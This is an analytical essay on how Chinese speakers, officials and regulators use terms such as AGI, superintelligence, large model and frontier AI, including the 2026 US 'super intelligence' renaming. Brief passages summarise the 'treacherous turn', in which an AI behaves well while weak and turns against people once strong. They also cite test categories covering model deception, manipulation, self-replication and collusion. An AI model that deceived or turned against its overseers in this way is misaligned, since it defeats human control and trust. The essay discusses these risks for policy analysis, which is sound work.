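Founders of Chinese AI companies often use the English abbreviation "AGI" in Chinese sentences. Chan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that "our destination is AGI" (我们目的地是AGI). Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, said that its original purpose was to explore "what AGI ultimately is" (AGI到底是什么). Yang Zhilin said he named his company Moonshot because he wanted to make a moonshot attempt at AGI, but Chan paraphrases this remark, so it isn't clear whether Yang used the abbreviation.

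The letters "AGI" don't always carry their Silicon Valley meaning, but they are probably a better guide to what a writer means than the Chinese term, tongyong rengong zhineng, which can refer to today's chatbots even in academic prose. Wang and Ma's *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, a philosophical discussion of whether AI could be conscious, describes tongyong rengong zhineng as "represented by ChatGPT" (以ChatGPT为代表). Liang and Zhang must have meant more than versatile AI, since their companies already had that.

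But the rest of the sentence supplies most of that information. A destination is a place one hasn't reached yet, so Liang's remark would have been almost as clear with the Chinese term. Using the letters "AGI" also doesn't define the idea, and Zhang's remark suggests that Zhipu's founders started without a definition. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, did define AGI, as a system with human-level general cognitive ability and a step on the way to superintelligence. That is close to the usual American idea, but we know this because Wu explained what he meant.

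The letters "AGI" are a poor guide to what a scientist means. Liu and colleagues use them for machines that may have souls, and Zhu uses them for a simulated child in a virtual kindergarten. Founders may use them because they are short, rather than because they share Californian ideas. Liang and Zhang were speaking in interviews, and "AGI" has three syllables where tongyong rengong zhineng has six. Chan's few examples can't settle whether founders who say "AGI" share those ideas, since Chan chose them to show that technology leaders are pursuing AGI and would have had no reason to include a founder who used the letters for an ordinary product.

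A rarer Chinese form, rengong tongyong zhineng (人工通用智能), might be a better marker. It puts "general" directly before "intelligence", as English does. Hannas and colleagues think "AGI" probably inspired it, and they hope it does not catch on. A writer who departs from the usual Chinese order presumably has the English concept in mind, but too few people use the form for it to help much.

When "AGI" appears in an English translation, the translator may have supplied it. Hannas and colleagues report that Alibaba's research academy announced a language model in 2021 with the goal of making it the world's leading "AGI" model. The Chinese term they print beside the abbreviation is 通用性的人工智能, which is closer to "AI with general uses".

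CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* has a more misleading example. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform that would be a basis for 自主可控通用人工智能. A closer translation is probably "general-purpose AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers". CSET's translation is "autonomously controllable AGI", which suggests a very advanced machine and a way to control it. The first four characters are a stock phrase meaning "self-reliant and controllable", and the platform's immediate aim was to bring AI into local industry, science and commerce. However, the institute also does research on AGI and may have hoped the platform would lead to it.

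### What the scholars say about danger

Official texts that mention general AI rarely describe its risks, but scholars are much more explicit. In *人工智能风险研究* (2020), Wang Yanyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences treats strong AI as the major AI risk of the future and doubts that current methods of governing risk could contain it. Wang gives several reasons, including that ethical constraints fail, companies do not regulate themselves effectively, and innovators treat no area as off limits.

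Liu and colleagues go further, writing that if AI reaches a certain level and an "intelligence explosion" follows, in which it improves itself faster and faster, the default result must be "certain catastrophe" (确定性灾难). The wording probably comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which they cite repeatedly. But the title of Bostrom's chapter is a question ("Is the default outcome doom?"), and they present the answer as settled.

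Liu and colleagues also adapt Bostrom's "treacherous turn" (背叛转折). In Bostrom's version, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. This requires a goal and a strategy, but not feelings. Liu and colleagues place the turn at the point where AI surpasses human abilities and is conscious as humans are, after which nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. Someone who thinks machines will never be conscious could therefore dismiss their version but not Bostrom's. They keep Bostrom's most useful practical lesson, that good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave later.

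The article treats catastrophe as certain, but only some of its proposed remedies address it directly, such as monitoring an AI's actions and interrupting those that violate human values. Others are general support for AI development, such as standard components for neural networks, shared training frameworks and public datasets. One may increase the danger. The article lists "the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness" (自主意识的不可控性) as one of three sources of danger, but its section on defences proposes exploring how AGI could "produce autonomous consciousness" (产生自主意识) as humans do, as part of a plan to make models easier to interpret by imitating human learning. The article doesn't discuss this conflict. It also came out of a project on "self-reliant and controllable" AI, whose title uses 自主 (zizhu) for China's desired self-reliance, the same word the article uses for dangerous autonomy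 in machines.

How remote the danger of losing control looks can depend on how an author defines strong AI. The 2016 essay reserves the term for machines with minds. It says that under the conditions of the time, machines would not run out of control except in the way that aircraft, dams or nuclear power can. By its standards, all machines then were tools, which could cause accidents but not form plans of their own. An author who defined strong AI by ability would have to worry about loss of control sooner.

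Texts as alarming as Liu and colleagues' may not be typical, since they themselves complain that Chinese academics and companies pay little attention to AGI safety. Four years later, in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, similarly complained that existing research treats AI only as an ordinary social risk. Weng wants planners to prepare for an AI "Chernobyl" with safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Company leaders seem to say less about danger, at least in Chan's account. Chan describes a senior DeepSeek researcher's warning that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years as rare. Zeng has been more outspoken, and in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) he explains to a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should come first.

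The survey by Zeng and Sun gives some idea of opinion beyond the published papers. In mid-2021, 68% of respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humans, and 77% said that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. Among the roughly 60 respondents with academic honours, the figures were 72% and 79%. The sample was not random, because the researchers spread the questionnaire partly through WeChat and their own contacts. Only about 29% of respondents worked in AI. In answer to an open question about the risks, respondents most often worried that strong AI would be uncontrollable, but many wrote about unemployment and the gap between rich and poor.

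## How do Chinese speakers use "superintelligence"?

Chinese has two common terms for superintelligence: chaoji zhineng (超级智能), literally "super intelligence", and chaoji rengong zhineng (超级人工智能), which adds the word for "artificial". The shorter term is in principle broader, since a person with an enhanced brain could be superintelligent without being artificial. It is also the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses enhanced brains as well as machines.

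Writers who mean only machines can use either term. In 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba chose the longer one, which matches the English abbreviation ASI (artificial superintelligence) part for part. China's foreign ministry and the state news agency Xinhua had to deal with the shorter one in 2026, after US President Donald Trump decided to rename AI. These are too few speakers to establish a rule about who uses which term.

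### Alibaba's step after AGI

Wu defined the term in a 25-minute presentation on Alibaba's path to AGI and beyond. In the passage that Chan prints in both languages, Wu calls AGI a completely new starting point (全新的起点) and says that AI will develop into a system that surpasses human intelligence (超越人类智能) and can improve itself (自我迭代进化).

Wu's definition requires both a level of ability and a capacity for self-improvement, while English definitions often require only the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines superintelligence as far more capable than AGI, and possibly as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A machine that far ahead of us but unable to improve itself would meet the paper's definition but not Wu's. One that was slightly better than people at everything, and able to work on its own successor,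 might meet only Wu's.

The second part of Wu's definition is also vaguer than it looks in English. Chan fairly translates it as "iterative self-improvement", but diedai (迭代, "iterate") is an everyday word in Chinese technology companies for releasing a product's next version. Wu's phrase could describe a model that helps engineers train its successor, or a runaway process in which each version builds a better one without engineers. Rendall and colleagues think that early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much AI engineering. On the weaker reading, then, something like Wu's second condition was already partly met by 2026.

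Liu and colleagues held that runaway self-improvement would inevitably lead to catastrophe. In the passage Chan quotes, Wu presents self-improvement as progress and doesn't mention danger, but a few quoted sentences aren't enough to conclude that he ignored the subject. Wu also had a commercial interest, since Alibaba rents out computing power and its customers will presumably want more of it if they expect superintelligence. He attributes the most confident claim in the passage, that AGI is now a certainty, to the industry as a whole.

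Wu's vocabulary is close to Silicon Valley's, but Chan finds that Chinese technology leaders don't give the very short timelines for advanced AI that some American executives do, and that they seldom suggest whoever builds it first will stay ahead for good. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued at a summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works.

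Yao's argument is hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of Wu's definition. If the leading system kept improving itself, a team that copied last year's version might fall further behind every month, though some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would quickly erase such a lead. Yao was talking about AI in general, so he and Wu don't contradict each other. But the tension between their views does suggest that people in Chinese companies can talk about self-improving AI without concluding, as many Americans do, that there is a race only one country can win.

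### Scientists who want to prohibit it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao (姚期智) of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the survey on strong AI.

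The statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the first part of Wu's definition. The scientists who signed it and Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, therefore seem to mean roughly the same thing by the term and to disagree about whether anyone should build it. Disputes about tongyong rengong zhineng are seldom so clear-cut.

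Signing this statement is much stronger evidence of worry than using the word "superintelligence", because the signatory has asked for something that would require sacrifice. But the statement lists concerns ranging from people losing their economic role to human extinction, and someone could sign because of any of them. Its original text is in English, so the Chinese signatories did not have to choose between chaoji zhineng and chaoji rengong zhineng. They also signed as individuals. Zhang Yaqin's career doesn't fit a simple division between companies that want superintelligence and scientists who fear it.

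### Washington renames AI

On 21 September 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the ordinary term "AI" for talks held alongside trade consultations. The next day, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in its official documents. He hoped other countries would do the same, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet, which reported the sequence of events a few days later.

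The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that Trump called the new term "much more accurate" and complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". That complaint doesn't really apply in Chinese. Rengong (人工), the "artificial" in "artificial intelligence", means made or done by people, and a caller who asks a Chinese customer-service line for rengong wants to speak to a human. The shorter Chinese term was still the natural translation, because chaoji rengong zhineng would have put back the word Trump wanted to remove.

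Trump used the new name, "super intelligence", for all AI, regardless of how capable a system was.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits in a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times. The next exchange is to take place by November, and the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump claimed less in a post quoted in AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

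China's list of outcomes included the same arrangements but not the new name. As etnet quotes it, the two sides agreed to establish a China-US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话), hold its next session in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. NDTV Profit, citing Xinhua, counts the AI understanding among eight outcomes. The two governments therefore used different names for the same dialogue, and only the American account mentioned an agreement to change the name.

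### Beijing's reply

On 26 September a journalist asked China's foreign ministry to comment on the American side's use of chaoji zhineng in place of rengong zhineng (人工智能, "artificial intelligence") when presenting the results of the visit. China Central Television published an unnamed spokesperson's three-sentence reply that evening. The spokesperson first said that the two leaders had discussed AI in depth. The second sentence was about the wording (表述) and contained the phrase that made the news, 尊重美方的提法, "respects the American side's wording". In the third, the spokesperson said that AI technology was still developing and invited all parties to exchange views and seek consensus (寻求共识).

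Each of the three sentences contains rengong zhineng. None contains chaoji zhineng, which occurs only in the question.

"Respects" is a careful choice, because one can respect someone's wording without adopting it. If the parties still have to seek consensus, they presumably haven't reached it, which casts doubt on the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the term. But the consensus could be about AI in general, and AFP noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account.

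The word translated as "wording" is tifa, which in ordinary Chinese means a way of putting something. The Party's set phrases are also called tifa, but the ministry specified whose wording this was and wasn't giving Trump's term the status of a Party formula. The website of the Party journal *Qiushi* carried the same text the next morning, so readers inside the Party got the same reply as foreign journalists.

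There were at least three English versions. One came from AFP and two from state media, in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) and the nationalist tabloid Global Times.

| Chinese | AFP | Xinhua | Global Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 尊重美方的提法 | "respects the US side's wording" | "respects their choice of the term" | "respects the phrase used by the US side" |
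| 结合最新形势 | "in light of the latest situation" | "in light of how the process may evolve" | "in light of the latest developments" |

The word "choice" in Xinhua's translation isn't in the Chinese. It makes the name sound slightly more like an American decision that doesn't bind anyone else, but it's probably a fair reading of what the ministry meant.

The other change matters more. In Chinese, the ministry invites talks that take account of the latest situation, while Xinhua's English says the parties will seek consensus depending on how AI evolves. A reader of the English could suspect that Beijing is waiting to see whether AI becomes superintelligent before settling on a name. The Chinese sentence begins by mentioning the technology's continuing development, so it doesn't rule this out, but it gives much less reason to suspect it.

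Global Times also wrote the American term as one word, "superintelligence", as English-language researchers spell the technical term, while Xinhua kept Trump's two-word spelling. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so 超级智能 can't show this difference and stands for both superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and Trump's new name for ordinary AI.

### Neither belief nor fear

A search of Chinese government statements for chaoji zhineng would find this exchange, but the exchange isn't a sign that Beijing had begun to think seriously about machines that surpass people. The ministry expressed no belief in superintelligence, because its only claim about the technology was that it continues to develop, not what machines can or will do.

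The ministry's reply doesn't express fear either, since it mentions no harm. Trump's new name for AI, which the ministry was being polite about, wasn't meant as a warning, since AFP reports that he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

The ministry's reply neither contradicted Trump just after a state visit nor adopted a name invented in Washington for what China's own plans and laws call rengong zhineng. The better explanation is that the ministry wanted to avoid both. This is a guess about motives, but it doesn't require the ministry to have held any view about superintelligence.

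Xi spoke at the same summit about keeping AI under human control, so it would be just as wrong to read the refusal to adopt the word as indifference. His remark is far more relevant to Chinese worries about advanced AI than the choice of term. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and the naming episode is not evidence for or against that judgment.

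### October and November 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials continued to use the term. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), published on 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi talks about developing and governing "artificial intelligence" with the United States.

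American officials used the new name, "super intelligence" (SI), while Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, mixed it with "AI". Its article *US, China plan AI incident channel* refers to "SI companies" and calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an "SI platform", but uses "AI" in its headline and "autonomous AI agent" in its text. The article also uses the phrase "advanced super intelligence", presumably because "super intelligence" alone no longer distinguishes the most capable systems from the rest.

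An "SI incident" here means an AI incident, large or small. The experts VOA interviewed expected the incident channel to deal with problems that AI can already cause. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chan's example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution considered incidents that affect the command of nuclear weapons. These could be catastrophic, but even these wouldn't require AI that is smarter than people.

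US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's purpose in similar terms in November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he called it "a new dialogue with China on SI" and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, put "superintelligence" in brackets after "SI" and used "AI" in its headline.

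Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the term did appear in an official Chinese account. Xinhua's Chinese readout has Trump saying that the two countries should cooperate more closely in areas such as farm products, energy and superintelligence (农产品、能源、超级智能). A few lines earlier, it has Xi calling for joint efforts against the safety risks of rengong zhineng. Xinhua used Trump's term when it paraphrased Trump and the usual Chinese one when it paraphrased Xi, which is probably what respecting the American wording meant in practice.

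The sentence about farm products comes from a Chinese state text and names superintelligence as a field for cooperation with the United States. It paraphrases a foreign leader who uses the word for all AI, and the word appears in a list of things that countries trade. Anyone who only counts keywords could wrongly conclude that the text means superintelligence in the technical sense, which would be startling.

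Readers of the English report wouldn't have seen it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's remark about AI but not Trump's list. The omission may mean very little, because the report generally shortens Trump's side of the conversation and also leaves out his congratulations on the Asia-Pacific summit China was hosting.

Trump's and Bessent's accounts of the meeting with Xi are easy to misread. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about super intelligence and agreed that at least some minimal limits would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to a Hong Kong report by 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control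 AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Taken literally, Bessent's words would mean that the two presidents had discussed letting superintelligent machines make military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) sensibly replaces "SI" with "AI". Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions an agreement on military decisions.

They don't mention the AI dialogue either, under any name. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" promised by the White House might simply be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it consisted of a few remarks in a conversation that also covered Taiwan, trade and telephone fraud. If the two governments meant a separate session of officials, neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks after the meeting indicate that it had taken place.

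## What do Chinese rules and plans call frontier AI?

Most Chinese rules and plans have no separate name for frontier AI. Plans call the most capable systems "large models", a term that also covers many weaker ones, while the main rules on chatbots apply to "generative AI". The literal translation of "frontier", qianyan (前沿), is common in official Chinese, but mostly to praise advanced research. Some Chinese scientists and institutes also use it for general models whose abilities could make them dangerous.

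### What "large" leaves out

"Large" is a vague description of how many parameters (the numerical values learned in training) a model has. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 large language models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters.

Size is also a poor guide to ability. In those tests Alibaba's QwQ-32b, with 32 billion parameters, scored 70% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion, scored 30%. QwQ works through a problem at length before answering and the Llama model doesn't, which probably explains much of the gap. An official who knew only that both were large models couldn't tell which was better at mathematics, let alone which would be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

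In English, "frontier" has become tied to that last kind of question. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of them is Chinese. Every policy that METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to take action, such as adding safeguards.

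Chinese standards documents treat large models as one technology among many. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the industry ministry (MIIT) issued with three other agencies, divides the AI industry into layers for basic resources, development frameworks, models and applications. It describes the model layer as "technologies and products such as large models". It lists twelve key technologies that need standards, with large models third, between knowledge graphs and natural language processing. The proposed standards for large models cover training, deployment, performance, service quality and the evaluation of generated content. A separate part of the scheme covers safety for AI in general.

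Describing models by size makes sense in a document about industrial standards. A ministry that wants factories and hospitals to use AI has to know how much computing power and data the models need, and "large" gives a rough idea of that. But a plan can promote large models without distinguishing a customer-service bot from a system that could find unknown flaws in a power company's software.

### General, industry, scientific and foundation models

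Chinese policy divides large models mostly by purpose. A general large model (通用大模型, tongyong da moxing) can do many kinds of tasks. An industry large model (行业大模型, hangye da moxing) serves one sector, such as steel or insurance. In June 2025, the industry ministry issued an instruction to coordinate the two kinds. The instruction was about spreading AI through manufacturing, though some have read it as an AGI policy.

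A scientific large model (科学大模型, kexue da moxing) is for research. The AI+ policy of August 2025 calls for faster building and use of these models (加速科学大模型建设应用). The Jamestown Foundation article translates the term as "scientific foundation models", but 大 means "large", and Chinese has a separate term for "foundation model" (基础模型, jichu moxing). That term describes a model's role as the base on which other people build products, and such a model need not be the best available.

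None of these labels shows how dangerous a model is. A scientific model that predicts how proteins behave could help design a medicine or, perhaps, a toxin. It might do nothing else well, so it would fit the label "general large model" poorly, yet specialists in biological risk would want to test it before many chatbots. The AI+ policy lists such models among things to build faster. Its drafters may well have known about the risk, but the name they used doesn't convey it.

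### Generative AI and the power to move a crowd

The legal category, generative AI, is different again. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which seven agencies issued in July 2023, define it as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. This definition covers such models regardless of capability, from a small image generator to the most capable model in the world, but arguably excludes a system that finds software flaws without generating such content.

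The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力) to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The words "social mobilisation capability" also appeared in Beijing's measures of May 2023. The Interim Measures define three terms, but neither half of this phrase is among them.

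The wording attaches these properties to the service rather than the model behind it, so a company could need an assessment for its public chatbot but not for the same model running in its own laboratory. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect public opinion, but much less so if the concern is that the model could help make a pathogen, since that could happen in the laboratory.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, but the European test doesn't depend on whether the model can sway public opinion.

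The Chinese assessment matters commercially. Xie and Zhao of the law firm Han Kun, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), call the assessment and registration the core regulatory requirements for generative AI services. They also report that, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences required in China, and didn't claim that the model behind them was dangerous.

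In a technical document of February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out what an assessment should examine under the headings of training data, model security and security measures. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University considers these the first substantive requirements for assessing the safety of algorithms set by a national body in China, though the document was not binding. CSET, which translated it, counts more than 30 named risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, which worry regulators in many countries. The document also includes guidance on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, and a check on the security of the hardware supply chain.

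A national standard with nearly the same Chinese title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), came into force in November 2025. China's market regulator, SAMR, issued it with the country's standards administration. Its appendix on risks covers "training data and generated content" (训练数据及生成内容), where it is natural to look for banned speech or stolen text but less obvious to look for a model's skill at cyberattacks, although someone could test for that through the model's output. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, uses "safety" in its title where the official English uses "security". In its introduction, CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

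CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, sees the same difference in model testing. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI, a November 2025 CAICT report found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

Regulators could in principle add a grade for dangerous abilities, because the Interim Measures provide for supervision by category and grade (分类分级监管) and require ministries to write the detailed rules. Inspectors can already demand to know the scale of a model's training data. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to go much further. According to AI Safety in China, he argues that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific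 high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. Such a law would have to specify which technologies it covers, and "generative AI" would be far too broad a term.

### Qianyan as a place to explore

Qianyan combines "front" (前) and "edge" (沿), and in its older sense it means the forefront of any field, including chemistry and history. Xi used the word this way in October 2018, when he told a Politburo study session that scientists should venture boldly into the "no-man's land" at the frontier of AI science and technology (勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区”).

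Xi uses "frontier" to mean the leading edge of knowledge, which he wants China to reach first. A new chip design, a proof about learning algorithms or a better robot hand could all count. The phrase doesn't imply danger or a model of any particular size. Another problem with the Jamestown Foundation article's claim about the Party's idea of "frontier" is that neither of the two phrases it quotes from the 2017 plan contains qianyan.

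A translator can easily turn this older sense into the newer one by rendering a Chinese phrase about cutting-edge AI research as "frontier AI research". The translation is natural, but an English reader in 2026 will think of OpenAI's or DeepSeek's latest model when the Chinese writer may have meant brain-inspired chips.

### The narrower sense

Scientists had begun to use qianyan for potentially dangerous AI by October 2023. That month Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin brought more than 20 scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park in England. Tsinghua AIR, the AI institute that Zhang leads, published the resulting statement in Chinese. It calls for worldwide action to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" (不受控制的前沿人工智能发展) from bringing intolerable risks to all humanity. The older sense of qianyan hardly fits here, because the statement does not call for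 action against cutting-edge research in general.

Less than two weeks later, governments met at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, as well as narrow AI at that level that could cause harm. The second group might include the protein model. The declaration mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

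China is listed among the 28 countries represented there, along with the EU, so its officials could accept the narrow idea in an international text. That is only weak evidence of what they mean by qianyan at home. The Interim Measures, which had come into force in China less than three months earlier, used generative AI as their category.

Chinese analysts also used the narrow sense when they wrote about foreign policy. In November 2024, CISS at Tsinghua previewed an American-hosted meeting of AI safety institutes and listed risk assessment and safety testing of frontier AI models (前沿人工智能模型) as the first agenda item. CISS was describing what other governments planned to discuss, so its use of the phrase shows that its analysts knew the concept, but not that Chinese regulators had adopted it.

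### Red lines from Shanghai

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, and in July 2025 the lab published a report on the first large set of tests based on it. The report defines frontier risks as high-severity risks associated with general-purpose models. It examines seven of them: cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation of people, deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

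The framework sets red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model below the yellow lines is in the green zone, where developers can release it and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen safeguards and control its release. In the red zone, they should suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk. Testers place a model in a zone by considering the setting in which people would use it, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

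No model in the 2025 tests reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none were in it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The cyberattack result predates the large advances of 2026, so it can't be used to judge current models.

The report uses "frontier" more precisely for risks than for models. It calls every model it tested frontier AI, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that solved about 5% of the tasks in a test of AI assistants, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 61%. The team included small models to see how risk changes with size, but the Llama model was not among the most capable models in July 2025.

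Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a later document from the same circle. They adapt the Shanghai framework to models whose parameters anyone can download, and limit it to those whose capabilities "in risk-relevant domains approach or match the current frontier". Size, popularity or skill at poetry would not make a model frontier under this definition. Because the definition itself uses the word "frontier", a developer would still need to work out where the current frontier is in, say, biology.

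(These authors call the second version of the Shanghai framework "Framework 2.0". It has no connection with TC260's Framework 2.0 apart from the number.)

The document also uses both vocabularies. Its co-publisher Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, introduces itself as a developer of "AGI large models" and lists China's first model with 10 billion parameters among its achievements, which suggests that companies still find size useful for advertising. A few pages later, the criteria for which models need special care don't include parameter counts.

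Concordia AI's staff work in both Chinese and English, which may be one way the narrow sense of "frontier AI" reaches China. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). None of these documents is binding on Chinese companies.

### A proposal at the World Internet Conference

In November 2025, the narrow sense appeared in an expert report on global AI safety hosted by the World Internet Conference, which the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, organises. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, and about 40 people contributed. According to AI Safety in China, the report warns of risks to strategic stability and "even human survival", and criticises how few countries take part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models.

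The experts wanted the United Nations at the centre of a broader system. Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity's survival and jointly restrict some uses of AI with weapons of mass destruction and missiles. They would share testing tools so that a danger found in one place triggered a warning elsewhere. In an emergency, agreed procedures could suspend a risky experiment or stop a model's deployment.

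This is a much more serious use of "frontier" than Xi's in 2018, but it came from invited experts. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Concordia AI concludes in its newsletter that experts rather than political leaders were still driving the discussion of frontier risk there. It would presumably have liked to report the opposite, so its judgment is fairly credible.

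### Agents

Chinese policy has meanwhile given more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. DigiChina's October 2025 lexicon entry sorts the Chinese terms for agents into two groups. One uses daili (代理), someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an estate agent. The other stresses independence and includes zhinengti (智能体), literally "intelligent entity", and the longer "autonomous intelligent entity" (自主智能体).

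Usage had not settled by then. CAICT called agents 智能代理 ("intelligent agents") in a 2025 software engineering standard, but its 2024 report used both that term and zhinengti ("intelligent entity"), sometimes with the English word "agent" in brackets. Since CAICT used both in one report, the choice of term is probably not strong evidence of a view about control, though in principle it could be, because 代理 can mean a proxy, who answers to someone, and an intelligent entity need not.

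The four-agency guidelines of 2024 listed agents (智能体) separately from large models. The AI+ policy of 2025 made the spread of agents a goal, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, and promoted "agents as a service" (智能体即服务) as a business model. Standards that CAICT helped write, including one approved by the International Telecommunication Union, test how well agents perceive, plan, carry out tasks and work together. As of October 2025, DigiChina had found no Chinese regulation specific to agents. Existing rules applied if an agent also counted as, for example, a recommendation algorithm or a generative AI service.

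"Agent" is closer to the idea of frontier risk than "large model", because it describes what a system does. An agent can delete files, spend money or break into a website, which a model that only writes text cannot do on its own. But the term covers both a program that books train tickets and one that looks for weaknesses in a hospital's network.

### One model, two vocabularies

DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model from May 2025 with 685 billion parameters, is an example of the mismatch. It can write, program and do mathematics, and anyone can download it.

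| Label | What decides it | Does R1-0528 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Number of parameters | Yes |
| General large model | Range of tasks | Yes |
| Industry or scientific large model | Field it serves | Not unless someone adapts it |
| Foundation model | Whether others build on it | Yes, when they do |
| Service needing assessment under Article 17 | Public offering and influence on opinion | Depends on the service |
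| Agent | Whether it carries out tasks | Only with added software |
| Frontier model, by the Bletchley definition | Ability compared with the best models | Yes in 2025, if the 2023 level is the standard |
| Green, yellow or red zone | Tests for each type of risk | Depends on the risk |

The Bletchley entry follows from the Shanghai results. R1-0528 beat the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on all eleven tests of general ability, and that version of GPT-4o was newer than any model available at the time of the Bletchley summit.

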